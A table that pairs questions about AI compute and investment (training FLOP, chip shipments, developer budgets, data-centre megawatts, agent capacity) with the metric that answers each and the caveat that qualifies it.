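| How capable will a model be? | Training FLOP, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency | Whether the count includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data |
| How long can budgets keep growing? | Spending, compared with cash flow and borrowing | Whether lenders still accept guarantees |
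| How much computing will the world add in the next two years? | Chip shipments in H100-equivalents, and chipmakers' capital expenditure | Whether rents show that chips are still scarce |
| How much of that computing will one developer get? | Its contracts and computing budget | Late deliveries and price changes |
| How much research is a company doing? | R&D compute spending plus research pay | How much computing serves customers |
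| Where could the largest future runs take place? | Megawatts under construction | Which chips the site will use |
| How many AI agents can run at once? | Capacity measured with real workloads | Memory speed and the length of requests |
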